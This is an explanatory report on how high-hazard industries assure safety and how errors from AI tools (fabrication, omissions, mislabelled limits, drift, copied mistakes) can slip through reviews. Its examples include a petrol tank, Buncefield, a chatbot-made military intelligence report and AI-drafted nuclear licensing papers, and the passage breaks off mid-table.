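# Safeguards against AI-introduced errors in high-hazard industries

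## How high-hazard industries show that something is safe, and where AI comes in

A high-hazard sector is an industry in which one failure can kill many people or do lasting damage. Nuclear power, aviation, railways and chemical processing are examples, and hospitals face some of the same problems. Before running a plant, companies in these sectors have to produce evidence that it is safe enough for its stated use, and somebody has to judge that evidence. Engineers call this process "assurance". An assurance regime is the set of laws, regulators, standards and company procedures that determine what evidence is needed and who judges it.

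AI is now used both in the plants and in the work of assuring their safety. This makes AI-introduced errors possible, meaning mistakes in a safety-relevant decision, document or action that come from an AI output. A few ideas that safety engineers developed long before machine learning explain where such errors can do harm.

The accidents that matter most in these sectors are very rare and very severe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees British nuclear sites. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, give inspectors benchmarks for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. If a site's yearly chance of such an accident is above 1 in 100,000, the risk is unacceptable. If it is below 1 in 10 million, inspectors should stop pressing for improvements. No plant will run long enough to confirm such figures from its own record, so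 confidence has to rest on an argument about how the plant could fail and what protects against those failures.

### A tank, an alarm, an operator and a shut-off

For example, a tank fills with petrol from a pipeline while a gauge measures the level. If the level climbs too high, an alarm sounds and an operator in the control room closes the valve. If the operator does nothing, an automatic shut-off closes it at a slightly higher level. Stopping the flow before the tank overflows is a safety function, which is something that must work to prevent or limit an accident.

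Having both an operator and an automatic shut-off is an example of defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. ONR's draft principles describe five levels of defence for nuclear plants, which apply fairly well to the tank. First, sound design and a sensible filling plan keep the liquid away from the top. If filling goes wrong, the operator can use the gauge and alarm to catch the problem. If that fails, the automatic shut-off stops the filling. A retaining wall holds any spill, and the emergency services deal with anything that escapes the wall.

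The arrangement is strong because the layers' chances of failure multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level climbs dangerously once a year, that the alarm-and-operator layer fails on 1 such occasion in 10, and that the shut-off fails on 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on 1 occasion in 1,000, so the tank overflows about once in a thousand years.

Now suppose that the shut-off and the alarm use the same gauge, and that a stuck gauge causes half of the shut-off's failures. The alarm then fails along with the shut-off 1 time in 200. The tank now overflows at least once every 200 years on average, five times the rate calculated by multiplication, even though neither layer is less reliable by itself. When two or more protections fail for the same reason, it is called a common-cause failure.

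Something close to this happened in 2005 at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator of major accident hazards in England and Wales. At 3.05 am on 11 December, the gauge on Tank 912 stuck while petrol kept flowing in. The tank's three level alarms all depended on that gauge, so none of them could sound. Control-room staff routinely relied on the alarms, so they were not an independent safeguard either. The automatic shut-off had its own switch, but it didn't work because the installers had left off the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position, apparently because they thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill at 5.37. The vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

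The supplier knew what the padlock was for but did not tell the installer or the site operator. Equipment can be in place and appear to work, yet be useless because of a mistake in the engineering work around it.

### Who makes the argument

The dutyholder is the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, usually the operator or licensee. At a British nuclear site, the licensee cannot delegate that responsibility, though its designers and contractors have duties of their own. The dutyholder's main tool is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965, and other industries have since adopted it. A safety case for the tank might claim that overfilling will almost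 never release petrol because two independent layers protect against it, and support this with test records, reliability data and the operator's procedures. If the layers share a gauge, they are not independent and the case fails, however good the test records are.

In Britain, a dutyholder must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate.

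The tank falls between these extremes. A separate sensor for the shut-off would cut overflows from about 1 in 200 years to 1 in 1,000, a reduction of 0.004 a year. If an overflow does £10 million of harm, the sensor saves £40,000 a year on average, or £800,000 over twenty years. If fitting it costs £1 million, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the dutyholder would probably still have to fit it, because £1 million is not grossly out of proportion to £800,000. HSE expects dutyholders to accept a greater disproportion when the risk is larger. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* tells inspectors to disregard whether the dutyholder can afford the measure.

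ALARP belongs to a goal-setting regime, in which the law sets the outcome and the dutyholder chooses the means and argues that they are sufficient. British chemical sites, for example, must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, a duty that HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats as equivalent to ALARP. ONR lets the dutyholder decide what a safety case contains and how detailed it is. In a prescriptive regime, the rules set a limit or specify what to build. A prescriptive rule for the tank might require a certain type of high-level switch and a test every six months.

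With prescriptive rules, an inspector can check compliance quickly and a small company does not have to invent its own safety argument, but the drafters have to foresee the technology. Goal-setting copes better with new technology but relies on judgement, and a poor safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Buncefield had management systems for filling its tanks, and independent auditors had examined them, but the systems were deficient and staff did not properly follow them.

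In practice, regimes mix the two approaches. British law sets fixed limits on radiation doses alongside its general duties, and regulators narrow the dutyholder's freedom through "relevant good practice", the controls they already accept as meeting the law in similar circumstances. A dutyholder that departs from good practice must show that its own method works at least as well. For an established technology, this settles most questions. AI is harder because there is little good practice to point to, so the dutyholder has to argue from first principles and the regulator has to judge a kind of argument it has seldom seen. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the report of a trial in which regulators and companies worked through proposed uses of AI together, mentions unfamiliar failure modes and the lack of an agreed method of assurance as possible sources of uncertainty.

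### Two routes into safety work

AI can affect a plant's safety by two routes. On the operating route, it is part of the plant's equipment or of the systems staff use to run the plant. On the engineering route, people use it to help produce the calculations, software, procedures, safety cases and licence applications the plant depends on.

The operating route mostly involves narrow machine learning, in which developers train a model for one task, such as finding defects in X-ray images, and then freeze it. The model is then an AI component, the part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from data. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, lists the likely nuclear uses: spotting anomalies in inspection images, predicting when a part needs maintenance, adjusting control settings, and guiding robots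 through areas too dangerous for people. Adelard generally assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service. If it continued to learn, the dutyholder would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

At the tank, such a component might compare the flow in the pipeline with the reading on the gauge and warn that the gauge has stuck. That would be a useful addition, provided that nobody removed an existing layer to make room for it. (A simple fixed rule could do the same job, which is worth remembering when a supplier offers a neural network.)

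The engineering route mostly involves generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Adelard expects nuclear uses to range from summarising plant data to drafting safety cases, and is particularly concerned about models that write and test software. It expects off-the-shelf products to increasingly contain AI-written code, so a dutyholder could acquire such code without having decided to use AI.

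An error could reach the tank by this route when an engineer asks a language model how much empty space the tank needs above the level at which the shut-off acts. Petrol arrives at 10 cubic metres a minute and the valve takes three minutes to close, so the correct answer is 30 cubic metres. The model wrongly uses a closing time of thirty seconds and gives 5, which the engineer copies into the design. Whenever the shut-off is needed at full flow, it will then work as specified, but the tank will overflow by 25 cubic metres.

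Rules written for equipment can miss this. They typically start from an item on the plant and cover what safety function it performs, how reliable it must be, how the dutyholder tests it and who may alter it. The language model ran once, on an office computer, and only a number from it reached the plant. The switch contains no AI and will pass every test of whether it trips at the specified level. The same wrong closing time may also end up in the alarm setting, the operator's instructions and the safety case that justifies all of them. It would then be a common-cause failure affecting layers that look independent on the plant diagram.

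Engineers have always made such mistakes, and existing assurance regimes go some way towards catching them. Dutyholders answer for their safety cases whoever or whatever drafted them, and ONR expects those cases to be open to independent review. Its draft principles also ask the owner to oversee AI-generated material and to disclose any substantial influence of AI on content or analysis. Adelard observes that many proposed uses of AI are in design and maintenance, where people may find it easier to verify an output than in live operation. Engineers may have weeks to catch a wrong set-point before anyone relies on it, whereas a wrong control action may take effect in seconds.

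The law therefore still applies to the engineering route, at least under a goal-setting regime, but the use of AI can go unnoticed. A finished calculation looks the same whether an engineer or a model produced it. Unless someone records which it was, neither the reviewer nor the inspector knows there is an AI output to examine, and the advantage of having time to check it may be lost.

Regulators' practical experience is also mostly with AI in equipment. ONR concluded from its sandbox trial that Britain's goal-setting framework is suitable for AI, but both applications in the trial used models trained on labelled examples to interpret images. The conclusion is reasonable for such systems, but the trial is much weaker evidence that the framework can already handle a language model that drafts part of a safety case.

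### How far AI is in use now

In April 2026, ONR reported only limited examples of AI in operational use in the nuclear industry, particularly where it supports safety-related functions. Some plants use AI to monitor their instruments. *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI*, a blog post by the consultancy Verdantix, reports that AI at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania flagged badly calibrated sensors before they could trigger costly reductions in power. Verdantix describes the benefit as saved revenue, and the post is not evidence that AI made the plant safer or less safe.

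The engineering route has opened much faster. According to extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that AI had been offered for nearly all of the 94 US reactors during the year and accepted for most of them. That is quick for an industry known for its caution. But the figure is a loose measure of adoption, because it does not show how many staff use the tools or for which tasks. Staff at a plant that has accepted an assistant may hardly use it.

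Much of the growth comes from two suppliers. Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, in August 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute helped to develop and validate it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Staff can use it to ask plain-language questions about a collection of regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, or to search for earlier events that resemble a current problem. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes a six-month pilot whose early participants included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. The other supplier, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners. These include NuScale, which is still developing its small reactors, so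 the total is not a count of reactors. NuScale is adopting Nuclearn's tools to retrieve engineering information and licensing evidence, and the two companies expect search times to fall by up to 80%, according to NEI Magazine (2026).

Some operators also build their own tools. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes how employees at Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the American South, have developed AI applications for maintenance, operations, safety and performance work, with thousands of documented uses across the fleet. The people who decide what the AI does are often the people who use it, which makes these applications harder for a dutyholder to track than a single purchase from a supplier.

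IEEE Spectrum stressed that output from the NIVA and Nuclearn models goes to humans and that the models are kept well away from plant operations. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to remain in charge of operating decisions for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article. This offers some reassurance about the operating route, but less about the engineering route, where a person may accept a wrong answer and carry the mistake to the plant.

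AI is also moving closer to operations. Atomic Canyon planned to start piloting a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. According to NEI Magazine, the assistant will guide staff step by step through equipment problems and suggest which part may have failed, with citations so that engineers can check the advice against plant records before they act.

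## How AI errors enter safety work and why they are missed

The wrong closing time in the tank example is one of several kinds of mistake that AI can introduce into safety work. A check that catches one kind may not catch another, so it helps to distinguish them before asking why people miss them.

### Six kinds of error

The best-known kind of AI error is fabrication, often called hallucination. A model states something false, or cites a source that does not exist or does not support the statement. For example, a language model asked how much empty space a petrol tank needs above its shut-off level might cite clause 7.4 of a standard that ends at clause 6. An engineer who looks it up will find the mistake in a minute. If the clause exists but covers something else, the mistake takes longer to find, because the engineer has to read the clause and judge whether it applies.

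Reviewers can't catch an omission by checking only what the model wrote. A model asked to list the ways a tank could overflow might give nine sensible ones and leave out the case where two pipelines feed the tank at once. A reviewer who checked the list would find all nine correct. To find the tenth, the reviewer would have to think through the problem afresh, which a tidy list does not encourage.

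A model can also give a real figure but mislabel what it measures. Engineers distinguish a safety limit, which a pressure or temperature must never pass, from an operating range, within which the plant normally runs. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 5 to 7 bar and must never exceed 10. If a document gives 10 bar as the top of the operating range, a search of the plant's records will confirm that the figure belongs to that vessel. But staff who follow the document could run the vessel with no margin below its safety limit.

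Narrow machine learning models typically go wrong when given inputs unlike their training data. A model trained to find cracks in X-ray images of one type of weld will still label images of another type "crack" or "no crack", because an ordinary classifier has no third option for unfamiliar welds. Its confidence score may be just as high as for the welds it was trained on.

Conditions can also drift while the model stays the same. Suppose the component that detects a stuck gauge has in effect learned to warn when the flow meter has counted 50 cubic metres more than the gauge shows. Over two years, without any sudden failure, deposits build up in the meter until it reads 20% low. If the gauge now sticks at the start of a filling, 62.5 cubic metres enter the tank before the warning, instead of 50. At 10 cubic metres a minute, the operator gets the warning 75 seconds late.

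Finally, people and software copy errors into later documents, as could happen with the tank's wrong closing time. Copying also hides where a number came from. The first document may include a note that a model produced the figure and that somebody should check it. If a second document repeats the figure without the note and a third cites the second, a reader may take their agreement as confirmation, though both depend on one AI output. An assistant that searches the company's records can also return the figure with a citation to a real company document.

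### How often models guess

Fabrication is easier to measure than most of these errors. A tester can ask questions with known answers and count how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, does this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

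Leading models differ widely in this rate. Artificial Analysis' article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Another of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Yet Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can know a great deal and still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

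These rates are percentages of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so they don't give the chance that an answer is wrong. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 30, which makes about 18 wrong answers. Another answers 30 correctly and guesses on 11% of the other 70, which makes about 8. The chance that an answer is wrong is 18 in 88 for the first model and 8 in 38 for the second. Both are about one in five, even though the first model's guessing rate is more than five times the second's.

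A low rate can also mean that a model rarely answers. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but this very small model was far from the top for accuracy.

The figures are a poor guide to how often a model will make errors on a particular engineering task, and could be too high or too low. They could be too high because the test measures general factual knowledge, whereas many engineering tools look up the plant's own documents before they answer, which should reduce guessing. The questions are also harder than much routine work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in late October, it removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to separate the models, so rates from before the revision are not comparable with later ones. The figures could be too low because a model with a guessing rate of zero could still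 leave a hazard off a list or confuse a safety limit with an operating range. A dutyholder that wants to know how often a model gets pipe-stress calculations wrong will have to test it on those calculations.

### Why a plausible error gets through

Many controls in a high-hazard plant are designed to catch breakdowns. A failing sensor's signal often vanishes, freezes or jumps to an impossible value, so engineers check that readings stay within a sensible range and fit a second sensor for comparison. In the tank example, the language model gave the spare volume as 5 cubic metres when the right answer was 30. A range check would accept this error because 5 cubic metres is a possible volume. Asking the same model again is a weak substitute for a second sensor, because whatever led it to use the wrong closing time may well do so again.

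Other controls, such as a colleague's review of a calculation and a manager's signature, exist to catch careless people. Reviewers have limited time, and they decide where to spend it partly by looking for signs of carelessness, such as mixed units, a missing reference or a paragraph that contradicts the previous one. These signs help because a person who is careless about units is often careless about the substance too. They are less useful for checking the work of language models, which write clean, well-organised text whether or not the content is right.

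Spot checks are also likely to miss an isolated error. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen pages of a 208-page document. If a careless author has left mistakes on 40 pages, the reviewer is almost certain to find at least one and will then distrust the rest. But if the only mistake is one wrong value, the reviewer has about a 1 in 10 chance of checking the page it is on. Otherwise the sample is clean, and the document seems more trustworthy than it did before the review.

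Reviewers can normally also ask the author where a number came from. An engineer who did the calculation can explain the assumptions, and often notices any mistake while doing so, but one who copied the number from an AI model may be unable to explain it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself, also makes it less likely that anyone asks.

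Reviewers can still detect AI errors. With a calculator and the valve's data sheet, a reviewer could find the error in the tank's 5 cubic metre figure in under two minutes. Reviewers miss it when they judge the document by its appearance and don't check the figure against the valve data.

### The ship that the US military nearly boarded

A military case from 2026 shows the whole path from a chatbot's answer to an action. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

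In the spring, during the war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

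The military relied on the report and made plans to intercept the ship. Some of the sources said aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials examined the report more closely only then, and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

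The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the chatbot's false conclusion. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers trust that format because an analyst has normally weighed the evidence before filling it in, which had not happened here.

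Several people must have read the report before the aircraft took off, but that gave less protection than it might seem because they were all relying on one answer from one chatbot. They were like several alarms wired to the same gauge on the petrol tank. Officials found the error when they checked the intelligence underlying the report.

Lillis and Cohen do not report what prompted the officials to look. If they were following a routine step before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though alarmingly late. If somebody just happened to feel uneasy, the military was lucky. The sources described conditions that make a repeat likely. Different parts of the government use different tools, with no common standard for verifying their output. Some older officials thought that AI had put analysts under pressure to work faster, and several sources said that young analysts were more likely to trust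 it uncritically. One source said this was not the only such hallucination in the intelligence community.

The same sequence could happen in a nuclear licensee's engineering office, even though a licensee usually has more time than a wartime analyst and someone in the company has to answer to a regulator. An engineer could ask a model a question, get a wrong answer, have the model put it into the company's template, and pass it to colleagues who trust the template.

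### AI-drafted transport rules

An error in a safety rule can affect more companies than an error in one company's documents, because it reaches every company that follows the rule. In January 2026, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation was planning to draft federal rules with Google's Gemini. The department's rules help to keep aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals safe. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

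Gemini's appeal is its speed, since writing a complex federal rule can take months or years. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes, and wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Delay can also harm safety, because an outdated rule stays in force while officials work on its replacement. But according to meeting notes, Zerzan also said the department did not need even a very good rule, only one that was "good enough."

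More than 100 staff attended a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in a few keywords, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. One attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would enter the Code of Federal Regulations. An experienced rule writer would spot that omission immediately, but a missing exemption in an otherwise complete rule would be harder to notice.

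The presenter suggested that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and that staff would correct any hallucinations. Some staff were deeply sceptical, and one said the plan seemed "wildly irresponsible". Writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, existing law and court decisions, and several of the staff doubted that proofreading could replace that work. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared Gemini to a high-school intern. Outside researchers were more divided. Some thought AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant, but warned that delegating too much to it could breach the legal requirement that agencies base rules on reasoned decisions.

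The plan also relies on the experts at a time when the department has fewer of them. When ProPublica published its report, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump's return to office. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a legal commentary, describes the plan as part of a wider attempt by the administration to do more with a smaller workforce. If Gemini drafts faster and fewer people remain to read the drafts, each draft gets less attention. ProPublica did not report that a mistake by Gemini had reached a published rule, so the objections concern the department's proposed process rather than any harm it had caused.

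### AI-written licensing papers

AI has been tried in nuclear licensing. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator. The tool generated 208 pages in a day, which the department said would usually take a team four to six weeks.

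One reason for the department to want this is that the United States now allows at most 18 months for licensing a commercial reactor design, according to the American Nuclear Society article *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing*. The department also cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center, which estimated that AI could cut drafting time and regulatory review cycles by up to half while improving accuracy. The department's formula for keeping people in charge is "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate".

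Gordian's design addresses fabrication. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains that the tool retrieves passages from source documents and bases its text on them, with citations. Experts also wrote instructions for each step, including a rule that the tool state only what it could cite. The tool flagged information that was missing from the source documents or inconsistent between them. This helps because people can overlook such problems through several rounds of review.

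An expert who evaluated the result judged it to be what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", or first draft. But a department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool needed refinement in distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. This is the same confusion as with the 10-bar vessel, and citations do little to expose it because both figures are in the sources. The need for refinement also fits poorly with the department's announcement, which said that Gordian's design ensured its output was "computed and verified, not inferred".

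The trial was a proof of concept with open documents, and no plant depended on the result. Neither the department's announcement nor the Nuclear News article gives the number of errors the expert found or compares the draft with a human-written one from the same sources. The trial is good evidence that Gordian is fast, but it does not show whether the draft was more or less accurate than a human team's.

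A few months earlier, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, had argued in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that promoters of such tools misunderstand what licensing is for. The documents are meant to make sure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. An engineer who works out a pressure limit learns what it depends on, and will remember this when somebody proposes to change the pump, but may learn much less by approving a limit in a finished draft.

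AI Now also expects the promised savings to disappear, because a model can produce text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors and omissions, and finding them may take more work than writing the document. In the case of the Gordian trial, if a team normally needs 20 working days and the tool needs one, checking the tool's draft would have to take at least 19 days longer than checking a colleague's to erase the saving. That could happen with a draft full of subtle errors, but it is a lot of extra checking for 208 pages. AI Now's evidence is also dated. AI Now cites a study in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower, and accuracy scores for models now several generations old.

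AI Now's better evidence comes from a 2025 review by two NASA researchers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, of proposals to use language models to write or assess safety arguments. By AI Now's account, they found no substantiated evidence that the models could do this properly, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it. They warned that automating a safety case changes what people do in a way that "might set the human up to fail". Better models alone do not remove that risk, because a tool that is right more often gives its supervisors less practice at catching errors.

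The people supervising the AI may also lack the expertise to catch its errors. AI Now describes a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to explain an image from a nuclear licence renewal application, and then to create a table like an existing one "but for the project in Pennsylvania". AI Now objects that somebody who needs the image explained is not qualified to work on a licence. Such a user would also struggle to notice if the new table carried over a permit requirement that applied only to the old project.

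AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. The evidence does not seem to justify a total ban, which would also rule out using a tool like Gordian to search human-written drafts for gaps. In that use, a false alarm wastes some time, while a correct one may prevent an accident.

The argument about understanding is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on the task. In the Gordian trial, experts who understood the reactor had already written the safety analyses, and the tool rearranged their work to suit a different regulator. If a tool wrote the original analysis, there might be nobody who had worked through the hazards from the beginning. According to Nuclear News, the Department of Energy's longer-term plans for the same technology include generating preliminary safety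 analyses.

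## Assessing the risk before AI is put to use

A dutyholder can prevent some AI-introduced errors by deciding what a tool may do, and working out what would happen if it were wrong, before anyone relies on it. High-hazard companies already assess new equipment this way, and they can follow the same order for AI. The assessor states the task, asks whether a simpler method would work, traces how a wrong output could cause harm, grades the risk and sets acceptance criteria. Someone then approves, restricts or refuses the use.

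In a fictional example, an AI assistant drafts isolation procedures for maintenance, and an engineer reviews them. The assistant is a language model with access to the site's drawings and past procedures. The shut-off valve on a petrol tank's inlet pipe needs a new seal, and before fitters can open the valve, staff must cut it off from every source of petrol and power. The isolation procedure requires them to close and lock the valves on either side, drain the pipe between them, check that no pressure remains, and disconnect the valve's motor so that the valve cannot move while somebody's hand is inside. It also lists the steps for putting everything back.

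### Stating the task and its limits

A risk assessment needs a more specific description of the AI's intended use than "helps with maintenance paperwork". A usable description states which equipment the assistant covers, which documents it draws on, who reads the draft and what that person must do before passing it on. It also lists excluded uses, such as live advice to the control room or jobs on equipment whose drawings are out of date.

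Limits on use matter because the same software can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, gives the example of language models that search reports of past incidents. Bye sees no regulatory concern when engineers use these models away from live operation to look for lessons. If the same system gave live advice to control-room operators, who have less time to question it, Bye would treat it like any other control-room advisory system.

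### Whether a simpler tool would do

Engineering standards favour the simplest technology that suits the job, because engineers can understand more of the ways it might fail. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States apply this to AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper that sets out principles but is not formal guidance. They warn that AI could complicate an otherwise straightforward system.

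At least two options are simpler than using a language model to write the isolation procedure. A library of approved procedures would cover repeat jobs. For new jobs, a conventional program could follow every pipe connected to the valve on a digital plant diagram and list the valves that staff must close. It would apply the same rule each time, and engineers could inspect that rule. The program would fail if the diagram were out of date, but so might the language model. The model's advantage is that it can also read free-text notes from old jobs and turn the result into readable steps.

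Adelard argues that conventional software is probably the better choice if somebody can write down a rule for finding the right answer. Where such software already works adequately, a dutyholder may struggle to show that replacing it with AI reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable. The case for AI is stronger where nothing else can perform the function, where AI performs it much better than the alternative, or where it spares people from a dangerous task. Showing that the AI can do no harm is not enough, because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator would also pass that test if every number it could produce were safe.

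The engineer could also write the procedure and have the AI flag any differences from its own version. Adelard suggests this kind of arrangement for complex or monotonous tasks, with the human making the final decision. If the model overlooks a pipe, the engineer may still have found it. However, this saves less drafting time, and Adelard warns that staff may come to rely on the AI to find their mistakes and so lose skill.

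### Tracing a wrong draft to the plant

The three regulators suggest asking whether a tool could introduce a fault, whether it could miss an existing one, and whether someone could verify its output by other means. The isolation assistant could do both, and someone could verify its output by other means. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, provides the details.

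Adelard describes a four-phase version for AI. The analysts first set the system's boundary. They could study the language model alone, or include the drawings it reads, the engineer who reviews the draft and the fitters who follow it. They then model the system from several viewpoints, such as the flow of data and the tasks people perform. Next they challenge each part of those models to find hazards. Finally, they decide which risks are acceptable and when to repeat the analysis. Adelard favours a wide boundary because nobody can list every way a trained model might behave, but analysts can work out quite a lot about what happens to its output.

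One way to challenge the models comes from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a long-established method in the chemical industry. A team goes through a process step by step and applies short prompts called guidewords. For a pipe, "no" prompts the team to ask what would happen if there were no flow, and "more" what would happen if there were too much. The same prompts can be applied to the assistant's draft:

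| Guideword | Error in the draft | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No step for closing a bypass pipe around the valve | Petrol reaches the fitters |
| Less | Drain for 2 minutes instead of 20 | Petrol remains in the pipe when they open it |
| Other than | Lock valve 12 instead of valve 21 | The pipe is still connected to the supply |
| Before | Open the pipe before checking the pressure | The check comes too late |
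| Part of | Reopen the valves afterwards but leave the motor disconnected | The tank returns to service without a working shut-off |
| As well as | Disconnect the next tank's alarm too | A second tank loses protection |

The disconnected motor is easy to overlook because the fitters go home unhurt and the plant appears normal. With the earlier figures for the tank, losing the shut-off would raise the rate of overflows from about once in a thousand years to once in ten. If the next test of the shut-off is six months away, the chance of an overflow before then is about 5%. Latent failures like this one and the missing padlock at Buncefield stay hidden until somebody needs the equipment, and Bye notes that maintenance has long been a source of them.

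Guidewords work well for finding errors in a document, but they may not reveal how the tool has changed people's work. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to that. Analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each control action, they then ask what hazard could arise if somebody fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

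In this case, one control action is the supervisor's permission to open the pipe. Giving permission is unsafe if petrol can still enter the pipe, so the analysts ask why a competent supervisor might give it anyway. Suppose that engineers used to walk along the pipework before writing a procedure, and would have seen a bypass that contractors added last year. Now the assistant drafts the procedure from a site drawing that does not show the bypass, and the engineers check the draft against the same drawing, so they find no discrepancy. The model has read the drawing correctly, and a better model would produce the same dangerous procedure from it, so the remedy is for engineers to keep walking along the pipework.

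Safety specialists have not settled on one method. At a workshop of the Hazards Forum, a British safety organisation, Thales engineer Rajiv Murali divided AI into assistance, automation and autonomy, and suggested the accident model behind STPA for the first two. A presentation by HSE (2025), which does not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy, proposed combining HAZOP with three other established methods: listing the ways each component can fail, working backwards from an accident to its causes (a fault tree), and counting the layers of protection against an accident.

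Engineers often put probabilities into fault trees and layer counts, as in the tank calculations. This is difficult with AI because, according to the three regulators, no method currently exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. A cautious analyst would therefore give the AI no credit as a layer of protection and check that the remaining layers are sufficient. The analyst also cannot promise to have found every hazard. Adelard accepts that the opacity of trained models undermines any such claim, and wants researchers to build a catalogue of AI failings with matching guidewords.

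### Grading the risk

Once the assessor knows how an error could cause harm, grading the use helps them decide how much evidence and scrutiny it needs. The three regulators grade uses by the AI's autonomy and the significance of its failure, which gives four regions. In region one, AI informs people's decisions and its failure would have little or no effect on safety. In region two, a failure would have equally little effect, but the AI acts with little or no human intervention. In region three, a failure could significantly affect safety, but people have time to verify the output before acting on it. In region four, a failure could also significantly affect safety, and people may not have time to verify the output.

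The regulators' region three includes tools that help design or maintain safety systems. The isolation assistant falls there when it writes a procedure for the tank's shut-off valve, so that procedure needs what the regulators call a robust verification process. They also warn about common-cause failure when several sites use the same AI. If twenty depots used the isolation assistant, it might omit the same step from all their procedures.

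Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, develops this scheme into two tables. The first grades the AI by its level of autonomy:

| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
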